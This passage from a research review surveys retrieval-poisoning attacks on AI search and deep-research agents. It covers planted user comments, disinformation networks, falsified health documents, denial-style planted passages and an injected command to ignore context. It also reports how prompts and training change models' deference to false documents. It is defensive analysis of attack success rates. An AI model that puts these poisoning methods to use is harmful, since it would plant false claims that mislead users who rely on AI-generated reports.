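A planted claim can also spread on subjects with many honest pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. On subjects such as restaurants in Austin or cancelling a Comcast subscription, the agents often retrieved the same few Reddit threads and other user-written pages, however the user worded the question. Anyone can comment on many of these pages.

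The Cornell researchers intercepted the search results of three open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to one result. They posted nothing online. The altered result reached the agents in 57–76% of runs, depending on the agent, and 22–37% of all reports named the invented entity. The paper's headline range for reports naming the entity, 38–51%, covers only the runs in which the altered result reached the agent.

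When the agents read whole Reddit threads, up to three of which ended with a longer planted comment, 18–31% of reports still named the entity. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved.

The manipulation was less effective on some subjects. In searches about weight-loss supplements, almost no user-written page appeared often enough to be a useful target. When agents received the altered result, an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30% of their reports, compared with 45–100% for an invented roadside-assistance service. In a larger test with 460 questions about supplements, one agent mentioned a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. The researchers ran that test after moderators of supplement forums responded to an early draft of the paper by reporting similar manipulation by real spammers.

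The web is full of restaurant reviews, so these subjects were not data voids in the usual sense. But no honest review contradicts a recommendation for a restaurant that doesn't exist, and the agent can add that restaurant to its list without removing a real one. The data-void explanation therefore works better if a void can also mean a lack of pages contradicting the false claim, not only a lack of pages on the subject. These rates are also not comparable with laboratory attack success rates, which usually require the false answer to replace a true one.

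### The Pravda network and ordinary bad sources

Assistants also repeat bad information from pages that nobody planted. AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) raises the concern that assistants may fill data voids with low-quality AI-generated pages. The Cornell researchers found that user-written pages accounted for 12.1% of citations by Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those by OpenAI Deep Research. They did not attack either product, so these percentages measure only possible exposure.

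The hardest case to classify is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard argued that the network was flooding the web with articles to influence AI systems.

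In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found much lower rates. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, mostly describing them as unverified or disputed. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary, the study concludes that these sites appear in answers because of data voids, not because of the flooding of the web.

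Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. NewsGuard started from claims the network had promoted, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for text promoting it. Its 33% is therefore a failure rate on deliberately difficult questions. A chatbot could also have picked up a claim from another website or its training data. The 8% counts references to the sites, including those with a warning. Neither figure isolates the effect of planting, because nobody could remove the network's pages and ask the same questions again.

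The data-void explanation predicts that the network's pages will appear mainly on narrow questions that reliable outlets have not covered, and Alyukov and colleagues' results fit that prediction. These results don't show that the network's output is harmless. A publisher that produces enough articles will fill many voids whether or not it intends to influence chatbots, so voids can explain where its pages appear in answers but not why it published them.

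### Harmful health documents

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (September 2025), Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues gave models documents directly, without a live search. This separates the model's own knowledge from the competition among web pages. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other health topics, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already labelled real web pages as helpful or harmful, according to whether they agreed with medical consensus. The researchers added false documents that a language model had written in several ways.

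The table shows how often GPT-4.1 reached the correct conclusion when it read one document and the question was neutrally worded.

| Document supplied | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| Helpful web page | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Harmful web page | 37.7% | 70.3% |
| Harmful page, rewritten | 60.7% | 86.0% |
| Harmful page, paraphrased | 62.9% | 83.4% |
| Helpful page with its facts reversed | 34.5% | 78.8% |
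| New text modelled on harmful pages about other questions | 20.5% | 59.6% |
| New text modelled on harmful pages about the same question | 6.1% | 39.9% |
| New text written from only the question and a wrong answer | 4.4% | 19.2% |

The first three rows show the effect of ordinary pages, and the rest show the effect of deliberate falsification. Rewriting a harmful page made it less damaging, perhaps because the rewrite lost some of its argument. The two sets also weight individual questions differently, which could explain part of the difference. Text written from scratch did the most damage. These figures are accuracy rates, so they do not show how often the model adopted the false claim.

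GPT-4.1 was much harder to mislead about COVID-19 than about general health, and the other five models showed the same pattern. After reading the most damaging kind of document, GPT-5 answered 31.1% of COVID-19 questions correctly, compared with 2.6% of general health questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers paid special attention to COVID-19 misinformation when training models after the pandemic, and that the models had also been exposed to a lot of public debate about it.

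That explanation is plausible but untested. GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both sets without documents, so knowing more of the answers can't explain its resistance. It may have been more confident in its COVID-19 answers. But the COVID-19 documents came from news sites and the others from the general web, so the harmful pages may also have differed in how persuasive they were. With so few questions, a handful of unusual ones could affect the comparison.

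Adding helpful documents restored some of the lost accuracy. On general health questions worded to favour the correct answer, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time after reading only the most damaging kind of text. Adding one helpful page raised its accuracy to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second. When eight of ten passages were helpful, accuracy was often close to 100%.

In another test, a ranking program chose the ten passages, and more than nine in ten of its choices were deliberately false. GPT-4.1 then answered only 13.0% of neutrally worded general health questions correctly. The false documents had been designed to rank well, but they also made up more than three quarters of the collection, so this result does not describe the ordinary web.

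## Strict, neutral and skeptical instructions under attack

Many of the attacks described so far were tested with prompts that told the model to answer from its documents, so part of the measured deference came from the prompt. An operator can rewrite a prompt without changing the model or the document collection. Researchers have compared three broad kinds of instruction. A strict instruction tells the model to answer only from the context. A neutral one tells it to answer using the context but doesn't specify what to do if the context looks wrong. A skeptical one tells it to check the context against its own knowledge before relying on it. All three apply to every retrieved document, unlike a warning attached to one source.

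### Answering only from the context

Fasolino gave the model a strict instruction and then altered the three passages it had to answer from. A program swapped a name or place, changed a number or inserted a negation. Many passages contained nothing the program could edit, so Fasolino sorted the runs by how many passages had changed.

| Passages altered | Runs | Fooled rate | Answers with a planted value | Abstentions |
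|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The fooled rate again covers only runs that were correct with clean passages. In the first row, the program tried and failed to make an edit, so the model received clean text and almost none of its answers became wrong. Altering one passage out of three made more than a third of the correct answers wrong.

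The exact shape of the rise is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for three altered passages runs from 51.5% to 92.0%. The rows also contain different mixes of questions, because some subjects have more names and numbers to swap than others.

The model gave planted values most often when two passages were altered. With three altered, it gave them less often and abstained more. Fasolino suggests that once no clean passage remained, the model refused to answer in cases where it would otherwise have answered falsely. The edits could also leave visible errors, such as an Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany", but an attacker who wrote consistent passages would remove that sign of tampering.

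The runs with unrelated passages, described earlier, suggest why the model accepted the false ones so readily. It abstained in all 147 of them, although it could answer 83.7% of the questions with no documents. It also abstained when ordinary retrieval missed the relevant passage. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's football team unaided, but with the retrieved passages it replied "Not enough information". Fasolino concludes that context replaced the model's memory rather than competing with it. On this account, a false passage succeeds because the prompt keeps the model from using its memory, the one source that could contradict the passage.

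The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. The prompt instructed the model to abstain if the passages lacked the answer, and the unrelated passages did lack it, so the 147 abstentions show that the model followed the instruction but not how it handles a relevant passage that contradicts what it learned in training. The experiment was also small, with one model and 37 questions, mostly about famous subjects.

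Newer models follow strict instructions much the same way. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. The 125 questions came with facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two things and the relation between them. Canedo scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely their words matched the correct answer.

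When the prompt contained no facts, the models averaged 0.299 if they could use their own knowledge and 0.035 if they had to answer only from the facts provided. With facts about an unrelated subject, the averages were 0.231 and 0.005. The strict instruction therefore caused most of the loss. The unrelated facts alone did little to suppress stored knowledge, and in two of the six models they did not suppress it. These facts did not contradict the correct answers, so Canedo's results, like Fasolino's, don't show what happens when the provided facts do.

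Canedo also found that comparisons of this kind can mislead when the instructions differ between conditions. An early version of the study used the strict instruction when facts were present but let the models use their own knowledge when they were absent. Supplying facts then seemed to make the models worse at the harder questions. The harm disappeared when the instructions matched, and Canedo withdrew the finding. Fasolino's comparison, in which clean documents slightly lowered accuracy, has the same mismatch, so it is weak evidence against retrieval.

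### One false passage, three instructions

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested all three kinds of instruction on the same false passages. The closest to a strict instruction was "faithful prompting", reported in an appendix, which told the model to trust the context over its own judgment. The six models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the differences between instructions are still informative.

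Each model read one false passage generated with PoisonedRAG's black-box method. It then chose between a true and a false answer, or replied "I don't know". The table shows the share of Natural Questions items that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Strict | Neutral | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 33% | 48% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 5% | 33% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 25% | 58% | 86% |
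| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 28% | 35% | 44% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 21% | 49% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 18% | 49% | 87% |

This partly fills the gap in Fasolino's evidence, because the passage directly contradicted answers that the models could usually give unaided. Under the strict instruction, GPT-4's score fell from 92% to 5%. The skeptical instruction recovered most of that loss, but every model still did worse with the false passage than with no documents.

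Su and colleagues conclude that skeptical prompting helps stronger models and may harm weaker ones. The harm was mostly confined to GPT-3.5, which lost 11 points on this dataset and 12 on HotpotQA but gained 2 on MS-MARCO. Llama 3 8B gained 9 points on this dataset and changed by no more than 4 on the other two.

The paper partly attributes the difference between models to how much knowledge they have stored. Stored knowledge can't explain all of the difference, because GPT-3.5 did almost as well as GPT-4 without documents. GPT-3.5 may have been worse at determining when to use its stored knowledge.

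GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved in different ways, which the share of correct answers doesn't show. GPT-4 chose the false answer in 53% of its replies under the neutral instruction but only 21% under the skeptical one. Claude's false answers fell only slightly, from 16% to 12%, and nearly all of its gain came from questions on which it had abstained under the neutral instruction. On HotpotQA, Claude's correct answers rose from 23% to 69%, but its false answers also rose, from 13% to 19%. An operator who considers a false answer much worse than no answer might reasonably prefer the neutral instruction in that case.

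Some of this may come from the wording of the choices. The skeptical prompt added options for declaring the context wrong and then picking an answer. It also reserved "I don't know" for uncertainty, whereas the neutral prompt offered it when the model could not find the answer. Both changes could reduce abstention without making the model better at detecting falsehoods. The options also included the correct answer, which a real user's question does not supply.

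The skeptical instruction also helped in a complete system that retrieved ten passages from a poisoned collection. Su and colleagues scored these tests with a measure that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those the model chose to answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 scored 44.9 with the neutral instruction and the Contriever retriever. The score rose to 70.0 with the skeptical instruction, to 60.0 with a different retriever, DPR, and to 78.0 with both changes.

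The skeptical instruction was more dependable than the switch of retriever. On HotpotQA, the same switch lowered GPT-4's score under the neutral instruction from 36.2 to 29.3, while the skeptical instruction added between 22 and 35 points with all five retrievers tested. GPT-3.5 again gained little or nothing.

### Checking a passage and choosing a source

An instruction to check a passage can fail to specify which source the model should trust when it finds a conflict, or can even give priority to the wrong one. Lai and Huang (2026) studied this in *FutureBench* with 3,629 questions about recent news events. For each question, they had a language model write a true passage, a false one and one without the answer, and the tested model read one passage at a time.

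The baseline instruction let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told it to resolve any conflict with the answer it believed correct. A second instruction, called Verify, told it to assess the passage's reliability and either answer from the passage or abstain. Verify raised the adoption of false answers in all five models tested on events that predated their knowledge cutoffs, even though it sounds more cautious than the baseline.

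| Model | False answers, baseline | False answers, Verify | Change on questions it could answer unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | +16.4 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | +12.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | +14.9 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | +37.3 points |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | +60.4 points |

Lai and Huang point out that a plausible, well-written falsehood can pass a check for relevance or coherence. Verify also did not allow the model to answer from memory instead of the passage. One question asked for the name of a caucus that two members of the US Congress had tried to form. Under the baseline, o4-mini gave the right name whether the passage was true or false. Under Verify, it gave the false name when the passage was false and abstained when the passage was true.

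In a further test, Lai and Huang used 902 questions about events after the models' knowledge cutoffs. When the instructions gave the passage priority without asking for a check, the models adopted false answers more often than at baseline. Adding the check then lowered the rate in all five models, so the harm came from giving the passage priority, not from the check.

Another instruction warned the models that the passage might mislead them and told them to prioritize their own knowledge. On the older events, it restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers lost under Verify. The models had already given those answers under the baseline, so this figure measures recovery from Verify, not improvement over the baseline.

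The baseline instruction told DeepSeek-V3 to give the answer it believed, but the published figures imply that the model still gave the false answer to about 63% of the questions it had answered correctly on its own. The false passage may have changed which answer the model believed.

On events after their training cutoffs, six models adopted between 72% and 94% of the false answers under the baseline. A model that has never encountered an event has nothing to check the passage against, so prioritizing its own knowledge makes little difference. Each model also read its passage alone, without the genuine documents a retriever would usually return with it.

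### Skepticism and brevity

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *DisarmRAG*, argue that earlier researchers overestimated poisoning because they tested it with unrealistic prompts. They began with a neutral instruction to answer from the contexts and added up to three sentences: one asking for a short answer, one asking the model to check the context and correct false information, and one telling it to use real-world knowledge. They tested five models against five attacks, including both versions of PoisonedRAG, under all eight combinations on the Natural Questions collection.

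The paper's headline result is that average attack success fell from 82.3% to 22.3% under commonly used prompts. However, the table it cites, which covers three of the models, averages about 77% and 27%. The appendix covers all five models and averages 73.6% and 22.9% for the same two prompts. (The 82.3% does match the appendix average for the three strongest attacks, but their average under the second prompt is 26.1%.)

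A more serious problem is that the two prompts differ in two ways. The first required a short answer and included neither check, while the second included both checks and had no length requirement. The appendix makes it possible to separate these effects. Each figure below is an average over the 25 model-attack pairs.

| Added to the neutral instruction | Short answer demanded | No demand about length |
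|---|---|---|
| Neither check | 73.6% | 56.0% |
| Use real-world knowledge | 51.0% | 35.1% |
| Check and correct the context | 47.0% | 32.5% |
| Both | 31.1% | 22.9% |

Adding both checks lowered attack success by 33 points when the prompt made no demand about length, and by about 43 points when it demanded a short answer. Skepticism therefore helps, but dropping the demand for brevity also lowered attack success, by 18 points without the checks and 8 points with them. Dropping that demand accounts for between a sixth and a third of the total fall from both changes, depending on which change is counted first.

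Brevity may help the attacker because it leaves the model less room to compare the document with what it learned in training. It may also affect the scoring. Dai and colleagues define a successful attack as a reply that contains the attacker's answer and not the correct one. They chose this rule because a model may repeat a false answer to correct it. But a longer reply is more likely to mention both answers, and the rule then counts the attack as a failure even if the model's final answer is the false one.

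Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, recommend separating answers that only mention the attacker's claim from answers that endorse it. In their tests, the choice of criterion could change which defence ranked highest.

The two checks had similar effects on average, but not against every attack. When the planted text contained a command and the model was GPT-4o mini, telling the model to use real-world knowledge left attack success at 73%. Asking it to check the context lowered the rate to 53%. (Both figures are for prompts without the demand for brevity.)

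Dai and colleagues' check lowered attack success, whereas Lai and Huang's Verify instruction raised it on familiar events. The difference in wording probably explains much of this. A model asked to correct false information has to use its own knowledge, but one told to answer from the passage or abstain cannot do so.

Dai and colleagues also tried three other instructions, which told the model to cite supporting sentences, to explain what was missing instead of guessing, and to treat the context only as reference material. These also seemed to help. With all three in the prompt, PoisonedRAG succeeded 16% to 48% of the time, depending on the model and the version of the attack. The test had no matching condition without these instructions, so the size of their effect is uncertain.

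All of these results assume that the retriever works as intended. Dai and colleagues show that a compromised retriever can undo most of the benefit of a skeptical instruction.

### Documents that explain away the right answer

A skeptical instruction relies on the model noticing that a document conflicts with its own knowledge. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested a planted document that openly states this conflict. It names the correct answer, calls it a mistake in earlier sources and gives a reason to reject it, so the model reads an argument against its own answer before responding. In tests without any defence, removing this denial lowered the attack's success rate by 17 points on average across four models.

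The study used 100 questions from each of three datasets, choosing only questions the system had answered correctly before the attack. For each question, the attacker planted one document of at most 100 words. The table averages results across the three datasets and compares DenialRAG with a single PoisonedRAG document, which simply states the false answer.

| Model | PoisonedRAG, no defence | PoisonedRAG, skeptical | DenialRAG, no defence | DenialRAG, skeptical |
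|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 61% | 90% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 41% | 86% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 26% | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% | 19% | 74% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 16% | 69% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 43% | 18% | 52% | 23% |

The skeptical instruction barely protected the two smallest models from DenialRAG. It worked much better with GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2, which matches the pattern Su and colleagues found in older models. Even so, about one attack in five counted as successful.

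That remainder may be too high. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, so a model that mentioned that answer to reject it also counted as fooled. Dai and colleagues' rule excludes those replies, which makes the success rates in the two papers hard to compare.

CorruptRAG, which describes the correct answer as outdated, was sometimes harder to resist. Under the skeptical instruction, it still succeeded on HotpotQA 45% of the time against GPT-5 mini and 37% against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5, which the study tested only without defences, gave CorruptRAG's answer on 79% of questions on average and DenialRAG's on 40%.

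Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that the two attacks differ in how much a model's memory helps against them. A model that remembers a fact well enough can reject a claim that the correct answer was always wrong, but it can't use memory to check whether the fact has changed since training. This limits skeptical instructions in general, because a model that rejected every claimed update would lose one of the main benefits of retrieval.

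A more elaborate check did not reliably improve on the simple skeptical instruction. AstuteRAG has the model reconcile the retrieved passages with its own knowledge before answering. This cut DenialRAG's success rate to 8% with GPT-5.2 but left it at 64% with GPT-5 mini. The skeptical instruction had reduced it to 20% on GPT-5 mini. The paper does not explain the difference, and an operator would have to test such a method on the model they use.

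### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might lead them to question a document without being told to. *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model, with a Qwen model of the same size trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The test used a neutral prompt and 100 questions from MS-MARCO.

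PoisonedRAG succeeded on 58% of questions with the ordinary model and 51% with the reasoning model. The success rate for a document containing a command to ignore the rest of the context fell from 65% to 32%. Reasoning apparently helped the model more against a suspicious command than against a plausible falsehood.

The researchers then wrote false documents that imitated the style of the model's own reasoning. These succeeded slightly more often against the reasoning model (61% compared with 56%). Song and colleagues propose that the model mistook the document for its own earlier reasoning, but they did not test this directly. With only 100 questions, a difference of five points could easily be chance. The attacks also became less effective as the reasoning models grew from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, so results from a small model may exaggerate the danger to larger ones.

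Reasoning can lead a model to elaborate on a false premise as well as expose one. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) switches reasoning on and off in the same models, because comparing separately trained models makes its effect hard to isolate. With no added information, reasoning raised accuracy by 9.9 points for a Qwen model and 13.0 points for Tencent's Hunyuan. With misleading information, the gain shrank to 2 or 3 points for Qwen, and reasoning made Hunyuan less accurate when it received two misleading items.

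Dai and colleagues' appendix suggests that the instruction can matter more than the type of model. With the neutral instruction and no length requirement, the five attacks succeeded on average 45% of the time against the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 52% against DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company that answers more directly. When the prompt demanded a short answer, the rates were 72% for R1 and 70% for V3. With both checks and no demand for brevity, they were 20% and 16%. Each model had the lower average on four of the eight prompts, so neither was consistently harder to mislead.

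In Lai and Huang's study, the change of instruction affected o4-mini, a reasoning model, the most. It had resisted false passages better than the other four models when it could choose which source to use. When the instruction gave the passage priority, o4-mini adopted 87% of the false answers, about as many as models that had shown little resistance before.

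## How training changes deference to false context

Two models can respond very differently to the same prompt and false passage, and much of that difference must come from how developers trained them. Some training is meant to make a model follow its documents, but training a model to obey users or learn from examples can also have that effect unintentionally.

### Rewarding the answer in the document

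*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) aims to correct models that answer from memory when a retrieved passage contradicts what they learned in training. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input, one preferred and one rejected.

Researchers built ConFiQA, a set of questions and false passages, from facts about frequently viewed Wikipedia subjects, which models were likely to remember. They had GPT-4 write short descriptions containing those facts, then replaced a name in each fact with another of the same kind.

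One question asks for the head of state of the country where Bobby Moore holds citizenship. Moore was an English footballer, so the dataset lists Charles III as the true answer. The supplied context falsely states that Moore was American and that Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, is president of the United States. The preferred response uses this context to reach Komšić, while the rejected response uses the real facts to reach Charles III.

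For each pair, training reduces the following loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x))])

Here x is the context and question, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability that the frozen original model gives to it. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original.

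At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the part in square brackets is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training triples the probability of the Komšić response and cuts the probability of the Charles III response to a third. With β set to 1 for simplicity, the part in brackets becomes log 9, σ becomes 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.11.

The loss does not depend on whether the document is true. If Moore had been American and Komšić were president, the same context and responses would produce the same loss. In the ConFiQA pairs, the preferred answer is always the false one, so each pair looks like a successful poisoning attack.

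*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), which added ConFiQA to its training data, points out that a model can answer familiar questions without reading the context. Training on many such questions strengthens the model's reliance on memory. False passages prevent this because only a model that uses them can give the expected answers. Passages about invented people would also require reading, but they wouldn't teach a model to accept corrections to what it has learned.

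The method worked as intended. This table covers ConFiQA questions that depend on a single fact:

| Model | False answer, before | False answer, after | True answer, before | True answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 92.3% | 25.6% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 69.7% | 44.3% | 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 78.6% | 40.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 74.3% | 43.3% | 11.6% |

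Bi and colleagues count the false answers as successes, but a poisoning study would count them as successful attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised Llama 2's rate of these answers only from 61.5% to 63.2%, so most of the change evidently came from training the model to reject the answer it remembered.

The researchers recommend this kind of training as standard practice. They also checked the models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and found that accuracy changed little. But they ran that test without any context, so it could not detect greater deference to false documents.

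No published study appears to have tested a Context-DPO model against PoisonedRAG or any other poisoning attack. The ConFiQA results show that such a model follows more of the false passages it is given, and the training leaves the retriever unchanged, so attacks should succeed more often. The size of the increase is unknown, because ConFiQA has no accurate documents contradicting the false passage, and its passages are plain descriptions without the persuasive devices attackers use.

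The closest available test, in *Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), used ConFiQA passages with the opposite goal. It trained models to give the true answer whether the passage was correct or wrong. The training method, TRACE, created data by having the model debate each question with a stronger critic while a third model judged. It then labelled each example by whether the model's memory, the passage or both supported the true answer. Training raised the probability of true answers and lowered the probability of wrong answers from the debate.

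The table shows accuracy on single-fact questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, correct passage | Qwen2.5 7B, wrong passage | Llama 3.1 8B, correct passage | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.4% | 11.3% | 76.4% | 24.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.7% | 22.0% | 73.8% | 35.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.0% | 26.0% | 82.6% | 39.3% |
| TRACE | 86.9% | 37.5% | 91.9% | 44.9% |

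TRACE improved accuracy with both kinds of passage, so training on false passages does not necessarily make a model defer to false context. The effect depends on which answer the training rewards.

Part of the improvement came from more complete answers rather than better choices between sources. TRACE also trained models not to cut their answers short, which helped because the test required an exact match. Removing that component lowered Qwen's average score by 4.1 points, while removing the debate lowered it by 2.8 points. TRACE excluded questions where both the memory and the passage were wrong, so it did not teach the models when to abstain.

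### Instruction tuning and who presents the document

Nearly all chat models go through instruction tuning, in which developers train them on requests paired with suitable responses. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) compared four open models with their versions before this training. The researchers paired each multiple-choice question with a persuasive paragraph supporting a wrong option, and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without the paragraph.

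Chat software labels each part of a conversation as coming from the user or the assistant. Han and colleagues put the same paragraph in its own message, labeled as either the user's or the assistant's. The table shows how often the models chose the false answer on Natural Questions.

| Model | From user, before tuning | From user, after | From assistant, before tuning | From assistant, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
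| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% | 77.3% | 66.4% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.7% | 92.4% | 65.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 84.3% | 62.4% | 82.9% |

Before instruction tuning, all four models were more likely to accept the paragraph when it came from the assistant than from the user. Afterwards, all but Qwen2.5 were more likely to accept it from the user. Han and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning shifts a model's reliance towards information from the user.

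The table also shows that all four models, including Qwen2.5, became more likely to accept a false paragraph from the user, and that three became more likely to accept one from the assistant as well. Only Llama 3 fits the description of a shift from one speaker to the other. GPT-4o, which had no untuned version available for comparison, chose the false answer 55.6% of the time when the user presented the paragraph and 27.6% when the assistant did.

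The prompt's wording could account for some of the increase. The researchers told the models to choose an answer "based on the document", so a model that had become better at following instructions would also appear more susceptible to misinformation. In a further test, they told the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed incorrect. GPT-4o's susceptibility rate fell by about 69% and GPT-4o mini's by about 20%. The paper gives these figures as percentage points, but GPT-4o's rate had averaged only 44%, which is too low to fall by 69 points. The open models' rates barely changed, either because the original wording was not the main cause of their susceptibility or because they mostly failed to follow the new instruction.

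The study can't identify which training examples were responsible, because the developers do not disclose their instruction-tuning data. In their poisoning benchmark, Zhang and colleagues suggest that alignment training may concentrate on what users type and neglect harmful content in retrieved text. That would help explain why heavily trained models remain vulnerable, but the benchmark did not test this explanation by changing the training.

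An operator could in principle reduce deference by moving retrieved documents to a different part of the conversation. These results don't show that any placement is safe, since moving the paragraph to the assistant's message made little difference for three of the four tuned models. The study also did not test separate tool messages, where many agents receive search results.

### Learning a false rule from examples

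Language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Developers can strengthen this ability with further training, but a model that is better at inferring rules from examples may also be more likely to apply a false one.

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FakeContext-Bench, a set of 3,500 items for measuring deference to false context. The items are five variations on each of 700 false theories, in subjects from physics to history. One prompt presents a personal theory of "motion force", in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, and gives three worked examples. The model must then calculate the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The false rule gives 24 newtons, while the correct calculation, which uses the change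 in velocity, gives 8.

The benchmark's main score is

Reality Rate = N_R / (N_R + N_C)

where N_R is the number of answers that match reality and N_C is the number that match the false rule. The score leaves out answers that match neither. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real answer to 49.57% of the questions and the false rule's answer to 40.43%, so its Reality Rate was 49.57 / 90.00, or 55.08%. It had the highest score of the six commercial and open models in the main comparison. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest, at 13.56%, and the other four scored between 37% and 45%.

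Between the 0.6-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, accuracy on ICLEval, an ordinary test of in-context learning, rose from 44.85% to 72.25%, but the Reality Rate fell from 27.58% to 24.12%. Li and colleagues describe this as an inverse trend, but the 8-billion-parameter model still scored 27.51%, so nearly all of the decline occurred between the two largest models. The safer reading is that larger models were much better at finding a rule but no better at judging whether it applied.

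The team then compared three kinds of further training. MetaICL trains a model on many tasks presented through examples. Symbol Tuning replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model must work out the task from the examples. J-ICL, the team's own method, also includes cases where the model should not apply the rule. The table gives the Reality Rates.

| Model | No further training | MetaICL | Symbol Tuning | J-ICL |
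|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 27.7% | 22.9% | 26.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.5% | 24.3% | 9.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24.1% | 22.3% | 8.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 4.3% | 20.3% | 43.3% |

The largest loss was on Qwen3 8B, where Symbol Tuning cut the share of all answers that matched reality by 14.95 percentage points, from 23.06% to 8.11%. Symbol Tuning barely changed Llama's score, but MetaICL nearly eliminated its correct answers.

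J-ICL trains on paired episodes that share a question and a correct answer. The examples follow the correct rule in one episode and a conflicting rule in the other, where the text indicates that the conflicting rule is private, hypothetical or not in use. Other pairs present different false rules, or the same false rule in different ways. The model learns only from the final answer, with no separate label for whether the rule applies.

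Across the four models, J-ICL raised the Reality Rate, the share of answers that matched reality, by an average of 9.20 points and ICLEval accuracy by an average of 5.84 points. The models therefore did not become more resistant to false rules by ignoring examples in general. But Qwen3 4B's Reality Rate did not improve, and even Llama, which had the highest rate at 43.3%, gave the false rule's answer more often than the real one.

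The episodes with inapplicable rules were essential. Without them in training, Qwen3 8B's Reality Rate was 17.3% instead of 34.0%, well below its score before any further training. The model did not seem to react only to words such as "private". When the researchers described a rule as either private or official but stated that it applied in both cases, almost 97% of the model's answers stayed the same.

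FakeContext-Bench scores can't predict attack success rates in RAG, because the benchmark uses worked examples as its false context, not retrieved documents. Removing the examples raised the Reality Rate of the untrained Qwen3 models by about 30 points on average, compared with 7.5 points for removing only the statement of the theory. Most planted documents make a claim without such examples. A model might also reasonably take the examples as a sign of the answer the user wants, even though the question asks for the actual value.

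### Training on false notices

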